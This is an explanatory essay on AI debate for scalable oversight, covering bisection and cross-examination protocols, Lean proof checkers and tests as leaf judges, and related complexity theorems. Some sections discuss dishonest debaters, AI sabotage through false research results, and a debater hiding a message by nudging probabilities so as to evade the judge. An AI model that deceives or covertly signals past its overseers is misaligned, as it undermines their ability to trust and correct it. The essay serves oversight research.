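# Replacing human judgment with proof checkers and executable tests in AI debate

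## How AI debate ends in a small claim, and what a machine can check

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, in most versions a person, decides which has won. The argument narrows as it goes on, so the judge rules only on the last small claim the debaters disagree about. This is called the leaf claim, after the leaves of a branching tree of arguments. Machine checks, which are fixed procedures that require no human judgment, can settle some leaf claims. For example, someone can run a program if the debaters disagree about its output, or use software to check a proof if they disagree about whether a theorem follows from its axioms. How often machine checks can replace the human judge is an open question.

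### The problem debate addresses

Developers train AI systems partly on human feedback. People rate the system's outputs, and training makes it more likely to produce outputs like the ones they rated well. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by whether people can demonstrate them or judge the results. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They can't demonstrate others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise when one is done well. With harder tasks, people can't tell whether the work is right even when they have the finished work and an explanation of it. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight.

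*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters, but no developer can pay experts to read a whole contract for each training example. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI system that does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The risk it addresses is sabotage, for instance through false results that nobody has the time or skill to catch.

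### The game and how it narrows

In the 2018 game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the debaters learn by playing against copies of themselves, as Go programs do.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A complete answer would need the whole tree of points and counterpoints, including beaches and temperatures, but the debate follows a single path down it. If both debaters are strong and choose their best replies, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between strong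 Go players is evidence about which opening was better. The exchange ends when one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge feeling sure is not enough, because a judge who had never heard about the passport would have felt sure of Bali.

Counting primes shows the narrowing more exactly. Alice says how many primes lie below some large number, and Bob disputes the total. Alice must then give the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, so Bob picks a wrong half and Alice splits it again, until they disagree about a single number. For a range of a billion, this takes about thirty halvings. The judge checks the arithmetic at each step, then tests the last number for primality. The same halving reduces a long deterministic computation to one disputed step, and theorists have proved which problems such protocols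 can settle.

All this depends on the 2018 paper's central claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The paper treats this as an empirical question, and the evidence is still patchy. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes debate as the leading protocol for scalable oversight, but points out that most of the encouraging experiments hid reference material from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines the narrower question of whether debate helps a weaker judge who sees both the task and the proposed answer, in domains such as code.

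Debates between people turned out messier than the prime-number example suggests. In their *Writeup* of work at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates over physics puzzles in which the dishonest debater dodged questions and steered the talk away from weak points. They responded with explicit recursion, in which the debaters single out one contested objection and the next round concerns only that objection. The final round decides the whole debate. Ambiguous claims then became a problem. In their worked example, a dishonest debater who has overcounted the primes up to 20 ends up asserting that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". This is true if the range includes 5, but then the debater has counted 5 twice. If the range excludes 5, the assertion is false because 7 is the only prime left. Their remedy is cross-examination, in which the opponent questions separate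 copies of the debater, who must answer consistently. The dishonest debater then has to choose one meaning before knowing which will be convenient.

### Why the leaf has to be right

If the judge errs at the leaf, the wrong debater wins, however well the earlier rounds went. In a paper for the UK AI Security Institute, Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. One of its key assumptions is "good human input". The others are that the debaters do not hold back winning strategies during training, and that the protocol defeats arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find. In the sketch, human judges, or models that simulate them, decide the leaves. Their random mistakes should average out over training but systematic ones would not, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the most challenging parts of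 the case.

A small experiment from 2018 suggests why. Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge and let it see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. But the lies that still worked clustered on particular digits, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, while errors on random pixels had been more scattered. Irving and colleagues suspect the clustering arose because the rules let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels. Even so, a liar who can choose what the judge sees will exploit the judge's weaknesses.

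Much of the theory does not address this problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgment as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect, and they design debates that consult it only a few times. Their oracle also covers search results, sensor readings and the output of other software, so even in the theory a person need not judge every final claim.

The idea of replacing the human judge dates back to the original debate proposal. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero, the Go program, as their debate model with the rules of Go in place of the human judge. They also imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, which ends in one inference about "free functors". The judge does not know what a functor is, but can see that the conclusion follows from premises both debaters accept. They concede that this will make readers uneasy, because people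 may be bad at checking logic in words they do not understand. Software that checks logic purely by its form does not have this problem.

### Proof assistants and tests

A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs as code. Lean is the dominant proof assistant in current AI work. A claim written in such a language is called a formal statement, and translating a claim into it from ordinary language is called formalization. The proof can come from any source, including a mathematician, an automated search or a language model. Nobody has to trust the source, because the proof assistant turns the proof into elementary steps and passes them to a small program called the kernel, which accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own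 kernels, explains that designers keep the kernel small because a bug anywhere else may stop someone from finding a proof but cannot make the kernel accept an invalid one.

Running code is the other machine check. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. *The Specification Spectrum* gives two examples for a sorting function, which should turn [1, 3, 2] into [1, 2, 3] and [1, 0, −5] into [−5, 0, 1]. A property-based test states a general rule, and a tool tries the rule on many generated inputs. Both kinds of test cover only the inputs tried. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that testing gives confidence, while a proof gives a guarantee for every possible input. That guarantee is only that the program meets its specification, a precise description of what it should do.

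### A debate about a sorting program

Suppose a shop asks an AI system for a program that sorts its orders by price. Alice says the program is correct, and Bob disagrees. The claim their debate ends on depends on what Bob objects to.

Bob may know an input on which the program fails. Suppose the program silently drops repeated prices. Bob claims that it returns 1, 3 for the input 3, 1, 3, and Alice claims that it returns 1, 3, 3. The judge settles the debate by running the program. Neither of the two tests above would have found the fault, since neither list repeats a number. One run can refute the claim that the program works on every list, but no number of runs can prove it, so more runs won't settle the debate if Bob has no failing input and still refuses to accept the claim.

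A proof can end the debate, but Alice first needs a formal statement of what "sorted" means. Write *x* for the input list and *y* for the output. The items in *y* must be in order, so that *y*ᵢ ≤ *y*ⱼ whenever position *i* comes before position *j*. This is not enough, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. So *y* must also be a permutation of *x*, with the same items, each appearing the same number of times. Lean's *Init.Data.List.Sort.Lemmas*, part of the system's own library, proves both facts about its merge sort. The permutation theorem holds for any way of comparing items. The ordering theorem has conditions, including that for any two items, the comparison must count at least one as coming no later than the other. A programmer who compares prices with "less than" instead of "less than or equal" violates this condition when two orders cost the same, so the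 theorem no longer applies. Bob could move the debate to whether the condition holds, and a machine could settle that too.

*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* recommends a shortcut that Alice could use instead. A slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification. Here, it might try every arrangement of the list until it finds one that is in order. Alice would then prove that the fast program always gives the same answer.

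Now suppose that two orders have the same price, one from Monday and one from Tuesday, and the program swaps them. Alice and Bob agree that it does. They also agree that the output is in order and is a permutation of the input. Bob says that the shop wanted ties left in order of arrival, a property programmers call stability, and Alice says that nobody asked for it. Another run would tell the judge nothing new, and so would another proof, since the dispute is about what the shop meant. (The slow reference program would not help either. It breaks ties by whichever arrangement it happens to try first.)

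Published verifications of merge sort differ on whether they prove stability. Toccata, a French research group, specifies that a merge sort returns a sorted permutation of its input. It notes that its version of the sort in the OCaml language's library is stable, but that "stability is not proved here". Lean's library proves stability as a separate theorem. So the property is easy to formalize, but a person must first decide that it matters.

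### Three questions about a machine check

A machine check must first be sound, meaning that it never passes a claim that is false by its own rules. Soundness depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the result to be reliable. For a Lean proof, this includes the logic, the kernel, the hardware and any axioms the author has added. Lean's manual warns that Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent, and a single inconsistent axiom makes every claim provable. For a claim about how a compiled program behaves, the trusted base also includes the compiler.

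The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes a missing check that let Lean's official kernel accept a proof of a plainly false statement, while an unrelated bug let an older version of the main outside checker accept the same files. Lean's manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, and for such proofs it recommends a tool that submits them to several independently written kernels. An error then gets through only if all the kernels accept it or the tool itself is faulty. Some risk remains, though the alternative, human judges, is not very reliable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes how often a check passes a false claim from how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. Automation removes most errors of the second kind, but it doesn't fix a check that is too weak.

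The formal statement must also be faithful, meaning that it has the same meaning as the original claim. Lean's manual states that the software can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the intended one. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, therefore proposes that a person check the statement and leave the proof to the kernel. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is short, but its proof runs to hundreds of pages. Miranda grants that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all.

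The saving is greatest when the statement is short and its definitions are familiar, but statements about software are often long and use unfamiliar definitions. An AI agent rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any input under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports two bugs that the theorem did not cover. One allowed a denial-of-service attack, which no specification had ruled out. The other was in the C++ runtime, which is part of the trusted base. In a debate, one side may also want to mislead. *Type Checking in Lean 4* warns that someone can redefine a term deep in a file that no referee will open, or use look-alike characters to hide a change. The opposing debater can expose the trick, but somebody must still decide which definition has the intended meaning.

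Some subjects may not allow a formal claim. Barnes and colleagues chose to study fuzzier questions because they were already confident about debate in formal mathematics. Irving and colleagues note that people routinely reason with concepts they cannot formalize, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still cites the subjective or fuzzy descriptions of many tasks as a reason to keep human verification. Miranda disagrees and sees no reason in principle why even love could not be formalized in a rich enough language. But even if a language could express love, people would still have to agree that a given formula captures it, and that looks harder than agreeing about ties in a sorted list.

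A machine can be useful in a subject that is only partly formal. A dispute over a contract may come down to whether the instalments add up to the agreed price, which a program can settle, or to whether a delay was "reasonable", which it cannot. The objection the debaters pursue determines which of these claims the debate ends on.

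## Theorems on narrowing a dispute to one step

The theory of debate treats all reasoning as a mixture of calculation and judgment, like the reasoning in the contract dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model the reasoning in dispute as a procedure, *M*, that runs for *T* steps. Some steps are mechanical, such as adding two numbers. The others consist of putting a question to the human oracle and recording the answer. For a language model, *M* would be a set of instructions in ordinary language, and the transcript, or record of the run, would be the text the model writes while following them.

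If the debate ends on a mechanical step, a program can judge it by carrying out that single step of *M* and comparing the result with what the debater wrote. A person has to answer only if the debate ends on a question to the oracle. How many steps of a useful procedure are oracle questions remains open. The theorems give no estimate, and they hold whether the answer is none or nearly all. Instructions in ordinary language also make it harder to tell which steps are mechanical, because a step is mechanical only if nobody needs judgment to follow it.

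Alice argues that *M* ends in "yes", and Bob argues that it does not. A protocol succeeds if the debater who is right always wins by arguing honestly, whatever the other does. The honest debater may spend only slightly more time than *M* takes to run, while the dishonest one may have unlimited computing power. The judge must do far less work than running *M*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this doubly-efficient debate, because the honest debater and the judge both have to be efficient. The 2018 paper left it to experiment whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, but under these conditions one can settle the question by proof.

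### Bisection

The first protocol, in Theorem 5.1, applies the halving from the prime-counting example to any procedure. The configuration of *M* is everything it has in memory at one moment. Alice states the configuration at the halfway point of the run. Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat the exchange on that half until one step is left.

Suppose the shop from the sorting example wants to know how many of its four latest reviews are complaints. The procedure has eight steps. It asks a person about each review in turn and adds one to a total after each yes. Run honestly, it goes like this:

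| Step | What the procedure does | Last answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask a person: is review 1 a complaint? | yes | 0 |
| 2 | Add 1 if the answer was yes | yes | 1 |
| 3 | Ask a person: is review 2 a complaint? | no | 1 |
| 4 | Add 1 if the answer was yes | no | 1 |
| 5 | Ask a person: is review 3 a complaint? | yes | 1 |
| 6 | Add 1 if the answer was yes | yes | 2 |
| 7 | Ask a person: is review 4 a complaint? | no | 2 |
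| 8 | Add 1 if the answer was yes | no | 2 |

Alice claims that the total is 3. Bob disputes it, so Alice must give the configuration after step 4, and she truthfully gives a total of 1. The mistake must then be in steps 5 to 8, so Bob picks that half. Alice gives a total of 2 after step 6, which is also true, and Bob picks steps 7 and 8. Alice now has to state the configuration after step 7. If she says that the last answer was no, then step 8 turned 2 into 3 by adding nothing, which a program will detect. If she says that the last answer was yes, step 8 is correct and the dispute is about step 7, so the judge has to ask a person about review 4.

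Half the steps here are mechanical, but it does not follow that half of all debates would end in a machine check. A dishonest debater needs only one false step and can choose where to put it. If review 4 reads "Arrived on time, for once", a liar will prefer step 7 to step 8. Making more of the procedure mechanical leaves fewer places for such a lie, but a single oracle question is enough to bring the human judge back. (Within the theorem none of this matters, because the oracle's answer is correct by definition.)

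As with the primes, if the result is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake. The first half does if Alice's midpoint is false, and the second does if it is true. An honest Bob finds the bad half by running *M* from the start of each half. The number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of *T*, so eight steps take three rounds and a trillion steps take about forty. Each honest debater does about as much work as running *M* once, and the judge asks the oracle a fixed number of questions, however long the run is.

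The weak point is how much the judge must read. The judge must look over a whole configuration in every round, so the reading grows in proportion to *S* log *T*, where *S* is the amount of memory *M* uses. For the complaint counter, a configuration is one answer and one number. For an AI system doing research, it might be every note and file in the project, which the judge would have to read forty times.

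### Cross-examination

Theorem 5.3 removes the dependence on memory. Alice writes the whole transcript at once. Bob names one wrong line and the earlier lines it draws on, and the judge reads only those lines to check the step. In the complaint example, Alice writes eight lines, Bob points to line 7 or line 8, and the debate ends after one round. The judge's time now grows with the length of one oracle question times log *T*. The logarithm appears because line numbers have more digits in a longer transcript.

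This is a technical form of the cross-examination that Barnes and colleagues used against ambiguous claims. Under the formal definition, the judge too can question separate copies of the debaters, and can read selected parts of the transcript instead of all of it. Separate copies are easy to arrange with language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the same model again with the earlier messages removed from its context, so that nothing in the context reveals which line Bob attacked.

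The proof has two cases. If the conclusion is false, at least one line of the transcript does not follow from the lines before it, and an honest Bob can find that line by running *M*. If the conclusion is true, an honest Alice's transcript has no such line, so Bob loses whichever line he points to.

### How many bits the judge must read

"One step" is a loose measure of the judge's work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a stricter one, called debate query complexity. For a yes-or-no problem, this is the smallest number of bits, from the input and the transcript together, that a judge must look at to be certain of the right verdict. The paper describes computations as circuits, which are networks of gates that each combine two bits into one by a rule such as AND or OR. A circuit's size is its number of gates.

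For a circuit, Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob points to a gate whose output is wrong given its inputs. The judge reads log₂(size) bits for Bob's pointer and three more for the gate's claimed output and two inputs, so log₂(size) + 3 bits are enough. For a circuit of 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) gates, the judge reads 33 bits. Doubling the circuit's size adds one bit. A machine can do the final check by comparing the three bits with the truth table for an AND or OR gate.

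In another version of the game, closer to bisection, the debaters walk down from the output gate to a single input, taking turns to choose the branch. The judge reads one bit per level plus the input, which is less than in the pointer version when the circuit is shallow and much more when it is deep. For a circuit with a million gates and a thousand levels, the judge reads 1,001 bits in the walk and about 23 in the pointer version.

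The paper's main theorem covers inputs of every length. The problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input in bits, are exactly those in the class PSPACE/poly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in *n*, with no limit on time. The suffix "/poly" means the computer also receives advice of polynomial length that depends on *n* but not on the particular input.

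The proof that log *n* bits suffice for this class starts from the 2018 result that debate with a polynomial-time judge can decide everything in PSPACE, and then applies cross-examination to the judge. Alice writes out the judge's computation as well, and Bob looks for a mistake in it. The converse holds because a judge who reads *a* log *n* bits can only ever look at roughly *nᵃ* different places, so the debaters can skip every other part of the debate, and the advice can be a polynomial-size table describing everything the judge might do.

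The judge cannot do much better. If the answer can depend on every input bit, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, or about 20 for an input of a million bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read lowers this minimum by at most three bits. It is harder to prove that some efficiently solvable problem needs noticeably more. A proof that such a problem needs log₂ *n* + 6 bits would also show that it requires circuits of at least 8*n* gates, and the best lower bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem is about 5*n*.

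*Debate is efficient with your time* presents these results as saving human effort, but every check in it is on a logic gate, so software could do the judge's whole job and the 33 bits would take no human time. If some of the gates were questions about human values, the number of bits would not measure how long a person needs to think about each question. The paper leaves such questions as an open problem. It also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which matters for PSPACE, where the disputed computation may be exponentially long.

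### When people give different answers

The theorems so far assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but people's answers vary. For example, some would call "Arrived on time, for once" a complaint and others would not. Theorem 6.2 therefore treats the answer to each question as random, with a fixed probability of yes that can be thought of as the share of people who would say yes. This makes the procedure's final answer random too, and the theorem assumes that the probability of a final yes is above 2/3 when the right answer is yes and below 1/3 when it is no.

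The protocol goes through the transcript one bit at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the transcript so far.
2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. They add the two and drop any whole part.
3. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
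4. Bob may object to Alice's probability. The debate then stops, and the judge tests that one probability.

If Bob never objects, the last bit decides the debate. The joint random draw prevents Alice from stating honest probabilities and then picking convenient outcomes. A single honest random number makes the sum random, so neither side can steer it.

Alice can misstate each probability by an amount too slight to detect, and over a long run these errors may add up to a false result. The theorem rules this out by requiring *M* to be *K*-Lipschitz, which means that changing every oracle probability by at most some small amount changes the probability of the final answer by at most *K* times that amount. A larger *K* means a more fragile procedure. Picking one review at random and asking whether it is a complaint has a *K* of about 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the average of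 many yes-or-no answers hardly moves when a few are slightly off, whereas changing a single answer reverses whether the number of yes answers is odd. They argue that a procedure as fragile as the odd-number test is hardly worth running accurately, since every survey of real people contains small errors.

The paper's leading example, however, is very sensitive to small changes in human judgment. If a contract passes only when people approve each of its 1,000 passages, lowering every approval rate from 100% to 99.9% reduces its chance of passing from 1 to about 0.37. A change of 0.001 in the approval rates therefore changes the outcome by 0.63, so *K* is at least 632. If judgments about the passages are clear-cut, Theorem 5.3 applies and one question settles the dispute, but if they are even slightly noisy, the contract needs Theorem 6.2 with a very large *K*.

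### What one disputed judgment costs

When Bob objects at an oracle question, the judge puts the question to people *r* times, works out the share who say yes, and rules against Alice if it differs from the stated probability by 1/(4*d*) or more. The protocol sets

*d* = ⌈150*K*⌉ and *r* = 192*d*² log 100,

where the brackets mean rounding up and the logarithm is the natural one. The number 150 keeps the accumulated drift in the final probability below 1/150. The formula for *r* comes from a standard bound on sampling error. It makes the judge's estimate accurate to within 1/(8*d*), except for a chance of at most 1 in 50.

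For *K* = 1, *d* is 150, so 192 × *d*² × log 100 comes to roughly 19.9 million human answers. At a minute each, that is about 166 years of full-time work for one disputed step. If Bob objects at a mechanical step instead, the judge executes it once, because running it again would give the same result.

Since *r* grows with the square of *K*, a *K* of 2 takes about 80 million answers, and the contract with a *K* of 632 takes about 8 trillion. *r* does not depend on *T*, but this saves work only for enormous procedures. For *K* = 1, if *M* asks fewer than 20 million questions in all, having people answer every one takes fewer human answers than the debate does.

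These constants were not optimized. The proof uses the 150 only to limit the drift, and it still works with *d* = 15*K*. This change lowers the honest debater's guaranteed chance of winning from 60% to about 55%. For *K* = 1, it also cuts the number of answers the judge needs by a factor of a hundred, to about 199,000. That is still a great many for one leaf claim, and the number still grows with *K*².

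The 60% is for a single debate, so a user would repeat the protocol and take the majority answer, which is right 99% of the time after about 130 repetitions. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked in a Lean forum whether the theorem's "3/5" was a mark out of five, Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, replied that it was a probability of success and only needs to be above one half.

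The question came up because Irving had just announced a machine-checked proof of Theorem 6.2. He called it "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". In the Lean version, the debaters are Alice and Bob, the verifier is Vera, and the protocol takes about twenty lines of code. The constants in the Lean version differ from the published ones, and the paper advises readers who are unsure to trust the formalized ones. The random draws are built into the Lean protocol, so the debaters do not have to produce them by questioning each other's copies.

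The formal theorem also covers less than the one in the paper. According to Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's entry in an index of Lean packages, the formal theorem establishes that the protocol gives correct results and limits the number of oracle queries each player makes. It does not cover other computing time or memory. It is slightly stronger in one respect, because it requires robustness only around the particular oracle in use. Lean has therefore confirmed the part of the theorem about human answers, but the claim about the debaters' total running time still rests on the proof on paper.

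### Honest probabilities that carry a message

The tolerance in the stochastic protocol gives Alice some freedom. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) ask what a debater could do with that freedom while still winning. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, but Alice also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance is to blame, which nobody has asked about. They model whether maintenance is to blame as a hidden fact with two possible values. Alice raises every stated probability slightly for one value and lowers it slightly for the other.

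They prove that nudges smaller than 1/(16*d*) barely affect who wins. Against an honest Bob, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that *M* ends in yes. But information about the hidden fact still accumulates in the transcript, at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the nudge, until most of it has leaked. For *K* = 1, the largest safe nudge is 1/2,400, so, ignoring constant factors, the leak becomes substantial after about six million steps. That is a long debate, but the protocol is meant for long procedures.

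Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob object to a trend as well as to a single probability. The judge then averages Alice's errors over a window of recent steps, which reveals a nudge that is invisible in one step. They prove that a window of 256 steps is enough to catch a steady nudge of 1/(16*d*). The nudging Alice then wins at most one time in 150, while an Alice who reports without bias still wins at least 60% of the time when the claim is true. The judge has to do more checking, which requires more human answers when the steps are oracle questions. A debater who hides the message in a different way might also evade this check.

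The leak depends on uncertain steps. The theorem about accumulating information assumes that every step's probability lies between 0.01 and 0.99, and Holland and colleagues note that nearly deterministic steps leave little room for nudging. A mechanical step has a probability of 0 or 1, so any nudge there is a clear error. Machine checks therefore limit the leak as well as saving human time, though they don't close every channel. Holland and colleagues' appendix describes a search with several correct answers, where the one the program returns can reveal something about the data even though a machine would pass them all.

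### What the theorems take for granted

All the protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues need a written procedure, *M*, that people could, with enough patience, have followed themselves. Its transcript must be something a person could have read in full and judged. In a variant of the theorems, Alice proposes a solution and *M* only has to check it. If the solution is a mathematical proof in Lean and *M* is the kernel, every step is mechanical, and nobody needs a debate unless the check is too long to run. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what to do about an AI system whose reasoning has no such transcript. There they face the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a flaw exists but the honest debater cannot feasibly find it.

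The honest debater must also be able to carry out the procedure, including the steps that query the oracle. Only the judge consults real people, so Alice and Bob have to predict what people would say, and the stochastic protocol requires very precise predictions. For *K* = 1 and a million steps, an honest Alice draws about 80 million simulated answers for each judgment before stating a probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate what AI systems can do. They also leave open whether the results would still hold if the oracle were wrong on some questions, which is the problem of good human input from the safety case.

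Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object to debate more generally because it assumes that the two AI systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. The first objection has little force against these theorems, which allow the liar to be arbitrarily stronger as long as the honest side can run *M*. The second does apply, because the theorems establish that an honest strategy exists and wins more often than not, but not that training will find it.

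### Claims without a fixed procedure

Much reasoning doesn't come with step-by-step instructions. For such cases, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* replaces *M* with a simpler agreement on how to combine the answers to smaller claims, such as by majority vote. Alice splits the main claim into smaller ones, Bob picks one to attack, and Alice splits that one in turn. After a set number of rounds, a person judges what is left.

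Suppose the claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 are lies. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he then has about a one-in-four chance of finding a lie. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single lie among the 50 could be decisive, and Bob would have to examine them all. The protocol lets Bob object that this argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice then loses.

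The sensitivity of a split, written *ρ*, is 4 in the case of the 66 papers. After *n* rounds, Bob's chance of ending on a lie is at least 1 in *ρ*ⁿ. With three rounds, that is at least 1 in 64, while the full tree has 99³, or 970,299, claims at the bottom. The debaters repeat the game until Bob is almost sure to have caught any lie, and each repetition that reaches the bottom needs another human judgment.

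The same paper proves that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better. It concludes that further progress requires dropping that assumption. Proof checkers and test suites are a natural place to begin, because their rules are open and a debater can read the code to work out in advance what they will accept.

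## Theorems on replacing the human judge with a known program

When the judge is a program whose code anyone can read, debate may not need two debaters. The theorem IP = PSPACE concerns interactive proofs (IP), in which a verifier questions a prover. It shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of any true claim in PSPACE and has almost no chance of convincing it of a false one. Two debaters can settle exactly the same class of problems before a judge of the same power. Debate still uses two because the proof of IP = PSPACE depends on rewriting the computation, and nobody can rewrite a person's judgment in that way.

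### Turning logic into algebra

The rewriting uses 1 for true and 0 for false. "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes *x* + *y* − *xy*. These formulas give the same results as the logic at 0 and 1, but they also have values at other numbers, such as 5, which the verifier uses to catch lies.

Suppose Alice claims that "*x* or *y*" is true for three of the four possible choices of *x* and *y*. In the new form, the claim is that *x* + *y* − *xy* adds up to 3 over those four choices. Four terms are easy to add, but with 30 variables there would be about a billion, so the verifier leaves most of the work to Alice:

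1. Alice adds up the terms over *y* only and sends the result as a formula in *x*. The honest formula is *x* + 1.
2. The verifier sets *x* to 0 and then to 1, and checks that the two values, 1 and 2, add up to 3.
3. The verifier picks a random value for *x* between 0 and 100, say 5. Alice's formula gives 6.
4. Alice must now defend a smaller claim, which is that with *x* = 5 the terms add up to 6. They do, since *y* = 0 gives 5 and *y* = 1 gives 1.

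All the arithmetic here uses remainders after division by 101. If Alice claims a total of 4 instead, the formula in step 1 must be a different straight line, such as 2*x* + 1. Two different lines meet at most once, and these two meet at 0. At *x* = 5, Alice is committed to 11 when the truth is 6. She escapes detection only if the verifier randomly picks 0, a 1 in 101 chance. A larger range of numbers makes this chance smaller. Each further variable adds one round, so thirty rounds replace a billion additions. At the end, the verifier works out the original formula once, at the random numbers chosen in the rounds. Extending the method to all of PSPACE takes further steps to keep the formulas simple, but the principle is the same.

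That last evaluation is easy for a program, because its code is available to rewrite, but impossible for a person. For example, a person can judge whether a customer's review is a complaint, and a computer stores that review as a string of 0s and 1s. But the person cannot judge a string with a 5 in the third position, because it does not correspond to any review.

A result relativizes if it stays true when everyone involved can consult the same black box. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, because with a black box that answers at random, some problems in PSPACE have no interactive proof with a single prover. Debate relativizes. A typical PSPACE problem is like a board game, where the question is whether Alice has a move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another move, and so on until she wins. In a debate, Alice and Bob play the game and the judge looks only at the final position. Every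 move consists of ordinary 0s and 1s, so the judge can ask a person about that position.

Chen and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from Irving's former team at the UK AI Security Institute that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Irving allows an exception when a verifier stronger than a person is available. His example is the self-proving models of Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, which answer a question and then prove the answer to a verification program.

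This exception covers machine-checked leaf claims. If every leaf is a machine check, the disputed procedure contains no questions to people, so one prover is enough. For a Lean proof, the judge can run the kernel, and if that takes too long, existing protocols can shorten the check. One by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum suits computations that split into many parallel parts, because the verifier's time depends mainly on the length of the input and the number of successive stages. Another, by Kilian, has even shorter exchanges, but it is secure only against cheating provers with limited computing power, and it requires trusting a cryptographic hash function.

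Some debate proposals replace the human judge with a language model. The model is also a program, so a prover could in principle prove what the model would answer. Such a proof would not be evidence that people would have given the same answer.

### What a second debater still adds

A prover can establish a true claim, but the judge learns little when no proof arrives. If the shop's sorting program drops repeated prices, Alice cannot prove it correct. The judge knows only that she has not succeeded, and she might just need more time. Bob's input of 3, 1, 3 shows in one run that the program is wrong. Somebody has to look for that input, and a prover who gains when the shop accepts the program has no reason to.

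Debate can also require less computation from the machines. The protocols of Chen and colleagues guarantee only that the honest prover's work is polynomial in the size of the computation, which allows a lot of overhead. In bisection, an honest debater does little more than run the procedure once, and the protocol needs no algebra or cryptography. But for bisection to work, one of the two debaters must be honest and able to do the work.

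An opponent can also object that the formal statement leaves something out, as Bob did about ties in the sorted list. Neither a kernel nor an interactive proof detects such omissions.

### One prover and a sample of human answers

A single prover can sometimes be enough even when the procedure does contain questions to people. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a share ε of the human answers are wrong. Consider a procedure that asks people a million questions and tolerates errors in 1% of the answers:

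1. Alice runs the procedure, predicts every human answer, and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole list. After that, Alice cannot change an entry unnoticed.
2. Alice proves with Kilian's protocol that the list matches the fingerprint, and that the procedure ends in "yes" if people give those answers.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, in this case 200, and Alice reveals them.
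4. The judge puts those 200 questions to people and rejects the claim if any answer differs from Alice's.

If more than 1% of the list is false, a sample of 200 misses every false entry at most about 13% of the time. A sample of 459 reduces this to 1%. If 1% or less is false, the result is correct anyway. The sample size does not depend on how many questions the procedure asks. Software verifies all the mechanical steps, and people answer only the sampled questions.

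The paper's four protocols differ in how many oracle questions they use. In the table, a false claim passes with probability at most 2^(−σ), and *d* is the number of levels when later questions depend on earlier answers.

| Setting | Cheating prover | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, with all questions fixed in advance | any | in proportion to σ/ε |
| Robust, with later questions depending on earlier answers | any | in proportion to σ*d*/ε, apart from logarithmic factors |
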